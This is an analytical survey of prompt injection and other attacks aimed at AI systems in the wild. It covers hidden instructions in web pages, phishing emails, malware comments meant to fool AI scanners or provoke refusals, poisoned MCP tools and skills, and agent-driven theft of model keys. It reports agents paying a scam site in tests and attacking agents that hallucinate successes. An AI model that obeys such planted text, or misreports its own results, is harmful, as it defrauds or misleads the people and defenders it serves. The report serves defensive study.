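Two of the security companies found pages that look much more like the work of criminals. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page also contained hidden text, meant for an AI system that reviews advertisements, stating that a compliance team had already approved the ad.

The page contained 24 injection attempts. Some were in zero-size type or positioned far off the screen. Others used several languages, or swapped Latin letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets so that a filter searching for English phrases would miss them. A script decoded one version only after the page had loaded, when a quick security scan might already have finished. The code labelled the disguises as numbered layers. The page's author seems to have worked through a list of known tricks,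 hoping that one would get through.

The seller had an obvious motive, because an honest reviewer would reject the advertisement. The attack was customised only in the broad sense, since it would have suited almost any AI reviewer. Unit 42 called it the first reported attack of its kind and said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad-checking agent. The page is therefore strong evidence of hostile intent, but it remains at level 2.

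Another scam tried to get money directly from AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as the documentation for a Python software package. Its owner had filled it with search terms so that coding agents looking for help with the package would find it. In hidden text and in a block of data meant for search engines, the owner claimed that buying a $3 developer licence would fix a certain error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site would display a fake licence key. Human visitors saw the same offer, so the page was also an ordinary fraud.

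Zscaler tested the site on its own agent, which could browse and pay with no spending limit, in a sealed environment without real funds. The agent paid when running on four of 26 models, which were two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler described the results as "measurable real-world impact", but they come from a laboratory test of a real payload. The researchers also checked the wallet for payments from actual victims. They found only payments larger than the price of the licence, which they thought might come from earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so an agent may have paid by card unnoticed.

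Zscaler's second example was a copy of DeBank, a site where people track their cryptocurrency. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it first in searches for DeBank and treat it as the authoritative source. No model accepted the copy when it could also see the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it had other pages but not the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had the copy alone. A user who followed the model's advice could end up on a fraudulent site, so an attack like this can do harm even if the model has no tools.

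Other accounts reported these attempts as successes. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) made this claim mainly in its headline. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, stated that the campaigns had caused financial losses, although Zscaler had reported none. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases could record a level 4 attack that nobody has shown to have happened.

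### The same pages in several reports

The collections overlap, so adding them together would overstate the number of attackers. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found and published in April 2026. The most alarming page contains instructions for an AI agent to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the payment. That page also appears in Unit 42's report from the month before.

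Sewani takes the exact sum and step-by-step directions as signs that the page was ready for immediate use. But in Unit 42's list of addresses, the PayPal account shares its name with a second site carrying the same text, and both sites have whimsical names involving pumpkins. A thief would probably have hidden the connection better and asked for a less noticeable sum. The page may well be a joke, although PayPal would presumably have transferred the money anyway. Neither report mentions a payment.

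Unit 42 and Zscaler also both describe a page that tries to make agents buy running shoes for $45. Its hidden text presents the purchase as part of a test that the agent will fail unless it buys at once. This could be a trick to pressure the model, or the page could really be a test. Zscaler links the page to an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, whose ten repositories each lead to a different website with hidden instructions, including the fake Python documentation. SC Media reported that other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The sites could belong to a fraudster finding out which pretext earns the most or a researcher studying what agents fall for. The payment links make fraud more likely, but Zscaler does not identify the person behind the account.

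Several of Sewani's other pages look like puzzles, jokes or self-promotion:

- A page that asks for a secret API key also tells AI readers not to reveal "the flag". In security competitions, a flag is the hidden text that players have to find.
- A comment that tries to make models refuse to answer has a label in the code describing it as "AI funnies".
- A blog asks AI systems to credit its author, and to keep mentioning cows.
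- A command to delete files names one particular folder. Sewani thinks it holds backups, but most computers would have no folder of that name, and the command would do nothing.

Sewani also argues that the same wording on several sites points to organised tooling. It may, but site owners copy from each other constantly. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions in their collection. One template, an instruction for AI visitors to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. People who only want to annoy crawlers share wording on this scale, so shared wording is weak evidence of organised crime. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

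### "Actively weaponized" and "limited sophistication"

Unit 42 concluded that indirect prompt injection on the web is "actively weaponized", whereas Google saw "limited sophistication". They differ partly because they used different data. Google studied an archive of mostly static pages. Unit 42 used records sent back by its parent company's security products, and some of the injections it found depended on scripts that run when a page loads, which an archive could easily miss. Google describes nothing as elaborate as the advertisement with 24 injections that Unit 42 found, so it either missed such attacks or did not consider them typical.

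Most of Unit 42's other material resembles what Google reported. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and attempts to get past AI content moderation at 9.5%. The 22 techniques Unit 42 lists for hiding or phrasing the text show variety more than skill, and many of them appeared together on the advertisement page. Across the collection, 37.8% of the text was in plain view. The most common way of persuading the model, at 85.2%, was social engineering, such as a claim to be an administrator or to be running an authorised test. Like Google, Unit 42 gives no total, so these percentages could be based on dozens of examples or thousands.

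Unit 42's severity ratings also make its findings sound worse. It rates each payload by what its author wants to happen, because defenders rarely see which payloads succeed. A single hidden instruction to delete an AI system's database counts as critical, even if no system that reads the page has a database to delete. Google doubted that such commands would work and attributed them mainly to experiments and pranks. In its conclusion, Unit 42 itself describes attackers as "already experimenting", almost exactly Google's phrase.

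The difference is therefore mostly in wording, although the fake advertisement is an important exception. All the companies involved have a commercial interest, since Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against such attacks and Google sells AI products that customers need to trust.

Google's phrase also needs qualifying, because a search for familiar phrases mostly misses attacks that are worded differently. It would probably have missed the note about a fictitious company policy that got past a detector in Nasr and colleagues' tests. An attacker with a particular victim in mind might also prefer to send an email, since the victim's agent could take a long time to visit a given website. The scans give a fair picture of crude, public attempts, and they found few clear signs of professional criminals among them.

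### Businesses, job applicants and academics

Many people who write text for AI systems to read want those systems to recommend them. Ordinary companies had adopted one such method, which Microsoft (2026) named "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations about other topics.

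Developers can train a model to treat hidden text on a page as untrusted, because it reaches the model as outside material. The text behind the button is harder to defend against because it arrives as the user's own request when the user clicks, and the assistant cannot easily detect that someone else wrote it.

Over 60 days, Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft said that every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. Some of the companies could have done it with little effort, because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

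Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or whether any customer got worse advice as a result. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a biased recommendation is hypothetical. The effect also varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The finding is therefore at level 2, though the motive is unusually clear. A criminal could use the same button to make an assistant trust a fraudulent investment site. States have a similar interest in what chatbots recommend and repeat, but a propaganda site can publish false claims without including any commands, so a phrase search would not find it.

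Job applicants have tried something similar. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting a job candidate, spread across 40 pages. One of Unit 42's examples is a personal website with invisible text telling AI systems to rate its owner as extremely qualified. These findings are a poor measure of how common the trick is, because applicants usually send their résumés straight to employers, and a web search does not cover those. Some employers plant instructions in their own application process to expose candidates who let an AI agent apply for them.

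Academics have hidden text in their papers for AI systems that help with peer review, the process in which other researchers judge whether a paper deserves publication. The practice came to light in June 2025, according to *Publish to Perish* (2025). *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that a July 2025 audit found concealed instructions in 18 preprints, which are papers posted publicly before publication. Most of the examples in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) are a sentence or two demanding a positive review or recommending acceptance. At least one also specifies which strengths the reviewer should praise.

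Such text can work in tests. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) summarises an experiment on 26 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. Carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews by four commercial models, or stopped the models from producing a proper review. This does not show that the cruder lines in the 18 preprints got anyone published, because human reviewers might not have used AI or might have ignored what it wrote.

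Authors may not need a hidden command to get a higher score from an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study in which researchers rewrote papers without changing the science, and AI reviewers scored the new versions an average of 0.45 points higher. An author who does this on purpose is also exploiting how a model reads, but an editor would find no hidden instruction in the paper.

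## Phishing emails and malicious files written for AI readers

Since 2025, security companies have captured dozens of samples of phishing emails and malware that contain text written for AI models. Phishing and malware are criminal with or without such text, so there is less doubt that a criminal wrote it than there is with hidden text on a website, where it is often hard to tell a criminal from a prankster.

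### The victim's assistant and the defender's scanner

An attacker may write an email for the victim's AI assistant to read. Even an assistant that can only summarise emails can pass on false information. In March 2026 the security firm Permiso demonstrated that text in an email could put false security alerts into summaries by Microsoft Copilot. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti told Underhill (2026, *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*) that the text became much more convincing once it appeared in the assistant's own window. Many people have learned to distrust emails from strangers but have less reason to distrust a summary they asked for.

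Other attackers write text aimed at the AI scanners that many security teams now use to judge whether an email or file is hostile. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* cites a survey by the security company Mimecast in which 55% of organisations used AI to detect and monitor threats, up from 46% a year earlier. The attacker wants the scanner to let the email or file through so that a conventional attack can go ahead. A false "clean" verdict would achieve this, and so might the lack of a verdict if the software treats a missing answer as a pass.

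### Phishing emails with two readers

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample looked like internal correspondence. It had the same address as sender and recipient and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. The message included the password for a protected attachment, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary, and the recipient might then open it.

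Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's account gives no number of emails, no period and no case in which an assistant followed the hidden instructions, so the finding is at level 2. Barracuda's other examples include an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. An employee who made the change would be sending the company's money to the attacker. Another was a résumé with an instruction for a screening tool to score it ten out of ten, which probably came from a job applicant.

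Barracuda had made a similar claim a year earlier in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025), reporting that its analysts had found attacks with malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. But the main example, which also appears in IDM's reprint of the *Threat Spotlight*, matches EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that researchers found, so it does not show that criminals were using the method.

Even when an email is plainly criminal, it can be unclear whether the sender meant to attack an AI system. In August 2025 a researcher found a phishing email to a Gmail user with hidden text that closely resembled instructions for a language model. The text might have drawn an AI security tool into long reasoning and delayed its verdict. But the researcher, quoted in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, could not be sure that the sender intended this. The text could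 also have been filler to confuse ordinary filters.

### Malware that claims to be harmless

When malware authors have written text for AI systems, they have mostly aimed it at scanners. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces the practice for Cisco's research group Talos, starting with FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment at the top, the script's author tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, but it contains no code for doing so.

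Someone submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many scanners. Over the next 15 months, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. Copying a comment is easy, so its spread is poor evidence that it works. Talos collected 84 samples of malware with text written for AI readers between January 2025 and July 2026, but they belong to only four families and probably have far fewer than 84 authors.

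The best-known early sample is Skynet, which an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the file that tells an AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report no malware. The researchers gave the file to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The program seemed half-finished. It set up resources it never used and displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research could only guess at the author's motive, and Skynet may have been an experiment.

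A malicious package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, is better evidence of criminal intent. The package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, imitates a popular tool for checking code. Once installed, it sends the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Koi Security's AI-based scanner flagged the package because of an unused line in version 1.2.1 assuring readers that the code was legitimate and tested. Although the line did not prevent detection, the case is arguably at level 3 because the text reached a working AI system.

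The Hacker News (2025) reported that developers had downloaded the package 18,988 times by December 2025. The downloads do not show that the text worked, because the package stayed online through neglect. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), a record in a public database of software flaws, lists the package as malicious from 20 February 2024, but npm did not remove it and the databases did not flag later versions. Koi Security does not know whether the text ever fooled a security tool.

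### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

In 2026 some attackers began trying to stop the model from giving any verdict. AI companies use safety filters, often called guardrails, to block conversations about subjects such as weapons, and an attacker can set off these filters on purpose.

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. The file opened with text made to look like classified documents about weapon systems, and the malicious code came after it. Cohen's team at the security company JFrog gave the file to several models:

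- Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setting, including the chatbot, direct access through the API and a coding agent.
- Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on the researchers' own machine all identified both the malicious code and the planted text.

In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the malware before the guardrail removed its answer. So a model that can recognise an attack may still be useless as a scanner. But the attacker benefits only if the surrounding software lets a file through when the model gives no answer, and JFrog did not test any company's complete scanning system. Cohen recommends sending such files to another kind of scanner or to a person.

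The campaign behind these files was ordinary theft on a large scale. SC Media reported that a variant called Hades searched developers' computers for access keys, cloud secrets and other credentials. SecurityWeek counted 471 malicious artifacts across the packages affected by the whole campaign, not just the files with text for AI. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) found that the text could disrupt poorly built AI scanners but did nothing against conventional detection. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* notes that the attackers used a JavaScript program to upload Python packages, which was an immediate warning sign. The company quarantined all six packages within 30 minutes of publication.

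Groups linked to states have tried similar methods. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac spyware that the researchers attribute, with high confidence, to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* explains that they imitate an AI analysis tool's internal messages and warn of expired tokens, memory errors and repeated failures. They are meant to make an AI agent conclude that its session has broken down and abandon the job. Whoever wrote them had thought about how these tools work, so the attack is closer to the narrow sense of "customised" than a one-line comment is.

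*macOS.Gaslight* (Paganini, 2026) notes that VirusTotal's static engines, which examine a file without running it, had not detected the spyware. But such engines generally look for suspicious code and don't follow written instructions, so the fake messages probably didn't help the spyware evade them.

The clearest case of hostile intent comes from Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a script containing a comment with a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon in the early stages of an attack on a Ukrainian target. The script installs a program that only this group uses. UAC-0099 typically targets transport and energy, and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026).

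This was a real operation by a state-aligned group, and the comment had no purpose except to affect an AI reader. But ESET reports no test of the comment and no case where it stopped a scanner. The group may not have known whether its target used AI. In other recent attacks, the group checked for conventional analysis programs, so the comment may just be one more easy precaution.

### How often the text works in tests

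The largest test came from Cloudflare, which lets customers run small programs called Workers on its network and uses AI to check them for abuse. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a script containing thousands of lines of "Notice to AI" comments in several languages. Cloudflare found it that March while investigating a surge of VPN and proxy scripts, so the script's author may only have wanted to use its network against the rules.

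The researchers then took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, inserted different numbers of comments, and had seven models judge them in 18,400 calls. Without comments, the models caught 67.3% of the scripts on average. With 20 comments, the detection rate of the most vulnerable model fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, several models flagged more of the scripts, and one flagged 91%.

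Cloudflare concludes that comments addressed to the model work best in small amounts, but part of this apparent effect is probably due to file size. Average detection was 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. The same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models struggled with large files whatever the comments said. They caught nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB. An attacker would do better to hide malicious code in a large, legitimate software library than to write comments to the model.

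In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That makes them worth trying, since the comment takes only a minute to write. But the attacker risks detection, because the text has to be readable and defenders can search for it. As Fetterman argues, a scanner should treat such text as evidence about the file, since honest programmers rarely have a reason to tell an AI scanner to stop reading.

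### Older ways of evading filters

Criminals were fooling automated filters long before language models. In one method, called text salting, they fill an email with harmless words that the recipient cannot see. Suppose a simple filter blocks emails in which more than 5% of the words are suspicious. A phishing email with 10 suspicious words out of 50 scores 20%. If the sender hides 950 harmless words in it, the score falls to 10 out of 1,000, or 1%, and the email gets through.

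Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda had identified more than 1 million phishing attacks that used text salting. LineaEDP's *Phishing* explains that the padding may also mislead language models, which read the hidden words and may judge the whole email harmless. Another email security company, Sublime Security, found emails padded with an Adidas newsletter and with an entire romance novel. "We did not see it work," its engineer Luke Wescott told IT Brew. The padding doesn't need to include a command and could also fool filters that predate language models, so the million emails can't all be counted as attacks designed for language models.

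Microsoft had a similar problem when it searched emails for invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to a model. Matches rose sharply on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for three months, but the emails Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to AI, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. The senders had instead put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them. This pattern accounted for about 96% of the matches by volume.

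Written instructions do give attackers some new options. Salting an email can at most lower its spam score, but an attacker writing to a model can ask for a particular result in plain language, without studying how the filter works. The attacker can also try to trigger a model's rules about nuclear weapons, which a spam filter doesn't have. The largest difference is that an AI assistant can act on the text it reads. When an old filter wrongly let a fake invoice into the inbox, the employee still had to believe it. An assistant that followed the hidden text in Barracuda's invoice email would itself tell the employee to change the payment details.

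## Poisoned agent tools and compromised AI software

Users can give an agent tools that strangers wrote, such as one that looks up exchange rates or searches customer records. A hostile tool gives an attacker a better position than a phishing email does, because the user chose the tool and the agent needs the tool's guidance to do the job.

Reports of attacks on these tools tend to treat three kinds of attack as one. In the first, an attacker writes hostile instructions for a model to read. In the second, an attacker puts hostile code in an AI package, where it runs whether or not a model reads it. In the third, a thief takes access keys from AI software by ordinary means, such as using an unchanged default password. Only the first depends on how a model handles text, so only the first is customised for AI in the broad sense.

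### How an agent takes on a tool

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, and it may run on the user's computer or on its publisher's. Connecting one usually works like this:

1. The user adds the server's address or package name to the agent's settings.
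2. When the agent starts, its software asks the server for a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs.
3. The software puts this list into the text that the model reads.
4. When the user asks for something, the model compares the request with the descriptions, picks a tool and writes the inputs.
5. The software sends the call to the server, sometimes after asking the user to approve it, and adds the answer to the text.

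The model has to treat a tool's description as guidance, since it has no other way of knowing what the tool does or when to use it. In *tool poisoning*, an attacker puts instructions for the model in that description. For example, the attacker could claim in the description of an exchange-rate tool that the model must first read a file of the user's passwords and include the contents as an input. The tool's server would then receive the passwords as part of a normal call. A user who sees only the tool's name and the exchange rate might notice nothing.

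He and colleagues' formula for an agent's context shows how this differs from a hostile email. With D for the tool descriptions, the context before step t becomes

H_t = (s, D, u, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_1, …, o_{t−1}).

A malicious email has no effect until the agent opens it, but a poisoned tool description is in the model's context from the first step and can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool. For example, the description of an exchange-rate tool could include an instruction to copy every message that the agent sends with a separate, legitimate email tool.

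An agent skill is a folder containing written instructions and sometimes scripts. A skill for preparing invoices might specify which template to use and where to save the result. The agent usually sees a short summary of each skill and reads the full instructions when a task requires them. A hostile skill is hard to recognise because legitimate skills also give the agent instructions. An instruction to upload the user's files, for example, could be an attempt to steal them or the purpose of a backup skill.

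Skills are also harder to monitor than MCP servers. The security company Noma Security points out that defenders can log what an agent sends to an MCP server and what comes back (Help Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, 2026). With a skill, they can see when the agent loaded it but can only guess which sentence in it led the agent to, for example, delete a file.

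MCP servers are more exposed than skills to a "rug pull", in which a publisher replaces a harmless tool with a hostile version after people have come to trust it. Many users set their agents to load the latest version of a server every time, whereas a skill usually stays the same until someone updates it by hand. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, describes attackers using rug pulls with skills too, by cloning existing ones and later adding malicious code to steal credentials. The security firm Zenity found that one family of these skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims is unclear, since one developer or automated system can download the same skill many times, and some people may have downloaded it only while it was harmless.

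The harm a poisoned tool can do also depends on the client, the program that runs the agent. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares seven clients, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, on features that could stop such an attack. A client can check tool descriptions before the model reads them, show the user the exact inputs of each call, warn about suspicious text, or run tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Showing the inputs would expose the exchange-rate tool's theft to a user who read them.

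Some of the best-known examples of poisoned tool content have no known victims. Noma describes one called ContextCrush, in which a coding agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library. Hidden instructions in it make the agent read local files and post them where the attacker can see them. In another example, called DockerDash, an attacker hides commands in a software image's metadata, and an AI assistant runs them when it inspects the image. Help Net Security presents these as real incidents but names no victims, so they are mainly evidence of what attackers could do.

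### Counting hostile tools

In November 2026 the security company Ox Security published *Plug and Pray*, a study of 542,207 open-source components analysed between July and October. It covered packages from npm and PyPI (the main public library of Python software), MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the flagged MCP servers and 26% of the flagged skills.

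These percentages cover only the servers and skills that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so they don't mean that a fifth of all MCP servers attack the agents that use them. If Ox flagged 100 servers in a collection of 10,000, 22 would contain hostile instructions, or 0.22% of the collection. If it flagged 2,000, 440 would, or 4.4%. The magazine's account does not give the number flagged, so readers can't calculate how many of the 542,207 components are hostile.

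It also doesn't explain how Ox decided that a component was suspicious or malicious. Ox could have searched for certain phrases, asked a model to judge, or had a person run the tool and watch what it did, and these methods deserve very different amounts of trust. The choice of method matters for Ox's finding that 44% of skills contained instructions to send data out. If that is also a share of the flagged skills, at least 18% of them told an agent to send data out without Ox counting this as prompt injection or tool poisoning. Some of these may steal data in a way that fits another category, but others may be harmless, such as a skill that sends a weekly report to a colleague.

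Of the components Ox judged malicious, 82% were judged malicious in the first version it saw. If those judgements are right, most attackers are publishing malicious tools from the start rather than taking over good ones, and a check for suspicious changes would miss them. But a harmless tool that a scanner misjudges would also look malicious from its first version, so the 82% figure doesn't show whether the judgements are right.

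Island's *your ai can be given secret instructions in plain english*, a scan of MCP servers in general by another security company, found at least one sign of manipulation in about 3.3% of server builds. These signs included typical prompt-injection phrases and output that changes what the user sees on the screen. They don't necessarily indicate an attack, since a security tool that contains sample injections for testing could show the same signs.

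The stronger reason to worry about these marketplaces is how little anyone checks them. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can verify the code. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a separate Ox survey of 15,465 public MCP servers found no vetting by the marketplaces and some servers with expired web addresses. A stranger could register an expired address and answer any agent that still connects to it. Ox, Noma and Island all sell security products, but the lack of vetting is easier to verify than any count of malicious tools.

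In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, which Google owns, found clearly hostile packages in one such marketplace. The packages were disguised as skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run with wide access to their own computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says they contained hidden routines for running unauthorised code and commands. With OpenClaw's access, such a skill could download more malware or steal private files.

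By this description, the OpenClaw packages were mainly hostile code. They would harm a user much as a fake browser add-on would, although the agent's broad permissions made the possible damage greater. Google's analysts report that attackers distributed the packages but not that anyone lost data, so the finding is at level 2. They also warn about legitimate skills that handle passwords insecurely. A scanner might well flag those too, which is another reason to check what a count of flagged skills includes.

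OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill in its marketplace, ClawHub. The scan looks for malicious code and unsafe instructions, and it can approve a skill, attach a warning or block it. The scanner still has to distinguish an instruction to upload a file for the user from one meant to steal it.

### The LiteLLM theft

The damage from the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, is far better documented. The attackers, TeamPCP, didn't need to instruct a model. They reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software.

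24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* reports that on 24 March the group exploited a known flaw in the Trivy scanner, and that LiteLLM's automated system then downloaded a modified copy without checking its digital identifier. The malicious program gained administrator rights on the server and installed software to steal data. The attackers collected keys for cloud services and AI providers, along with other credentials.

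TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several other projects. Google's analysts call its credential-stealing program SANDCLOCK and say the group used it to take secrets from build environments, the systems companies use to assemble and test their software. These systems often hold keys to everything the software needs. The group then made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and data-theft gangs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, helped many victims.

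The security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock found credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines, 24tv.ua reported. The organisations included Cisco, Samsung and Deutsche Bahn. An organisation's appearance in the data doesn't show that someone used its keys to break in. Almost five months later, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said some of the keys still worked, although affected organisations had said they had replaced them all.

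This is a level 4 theft, and TeamPCP's record across several projects arguably raises it to level 5. The group has also put text in its malware to confuse AI scanners, so it knows about methods aimed at models, but its known earnings come from stolen credentials.

Google's analysts suggest that an intruder inside an AI gateway could also use a company's own models and tools to find sensitive information and move further into its network. This has no close equivalent in a conventional break-in. The analysts do not say that TeamPCP did it.

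### Agents that hunt for model keys

In November 2026 Amazon described a campaign that used AI and, in a limited sense, targeted it. The attackers used AI agents to steal model keys from AI applications whose owners had left them exposed on the internet. Amazon thinks the agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find a system's weaknesses. In ARTEX, a planning agent divides an objective into smaller tasks for other agents to carry out.

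Amazon learned of the campaign from requests the agents sent to MadPot, its network of decoy systems. MadPot captured them between 3 October and 5 November, according to CJ Moses on Amazon's security blog. Some of the decoys posed as services for reaching language models. An agent's software normally sends the model the instructions and results so far with each request, so whoever runs the service can read them. The ARTEX agents sent the decoys records of their operators' instructions, their targets and their apparent results.

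In the main campaign, the agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted API keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The models that ran the search used keys from this pool, so the keys' owners were billed. Such an operation can sustain itself as long as the keys it finds provide at least as much model use as the search consumes. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators had the agents work through a fixed sequence of countries, favour companies' live systems over personal projects, and grade every key by whether it worked and what it could reach.

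The agents mostly broke in, or tried to, by familiar methods. Columbus Post lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known flaws. One of the flaws, in an application builder called Langflow, had been on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025. Amazon stressed that most of the weaknesses were old and that the agents added speed and persistence.

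Amazon's analysts could not verify the outcomes that the agents reported, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon Uncovers AI Agent Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify, and Other Apps* (2026). This is a serious limitation, because agents can be wrong about their own work. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* mentions Check Point research in which ARTEX agents failed and hallucinated successes. The records show an organised attempt at theft and name hundreds of targets, but the attackers did not necessarily breach every target, and the number of actual victims is unknown.

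It is also uncertain who was responsible. Amazon has only moderate confidence both that the agents ran on ARTEX and that the people behind them were various groups linked to China. It based the link on instructions in simplified Chinese, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of targets, and tools that such groups tend to use. The tools are the weakest evidence. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* notes that a Chinese engineer reportedly developed ARTEX, and anyone could download it. The FBI found that attackers using it mostly chose Chinese models, partly because they were cheap. The operators' rule against attacking targets in mainland China is stronger evidence, but it would also be a sensible precaution for a criminal living there, so a link to China doesn't establish that this was a state operation.

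*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that took 53 fake Amazon credentials from decoy servers over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the machines tried the credentials on the cheapest model in Amazon's Bedrock service. An Amazon account has many other uses, so the thieves evidently wanted access to models.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that a gateway may also have permissions in a company's cloud account and connections to its internal services, so a break-in can yield more than model keys. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 internet addresses, to exploit one flaw in LiteLLM. The flaw was in a feature that tests connections to model providers. An attacker could make the gateway connect to the attacker's server instead and send it the gateway's master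 key and provider keys. Web developers have dealt with this type of flaw, called server-side request forgery, since long before language models.

Some attackers send text to the models they find, mainly to see what is there. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw two IP addresses send tens of thousands of requests to exposed AI services. The senders asked simple questions, such as how many states the US has, to work out which model was answering without raising an alarm.

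NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control) that appeared in July 2026, attacks AI software alongside established targets. It searches for exposed AI programs, and its control software gives MCP servers the highest priority. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that the security team XLab measured the attacks NadMesh sent and found that 0.78% were attempts to run commands through MCP. Another 30.31% targeted Docker, a system for running packaged software, and 22.28% targeted Jenkins, which automates software building.

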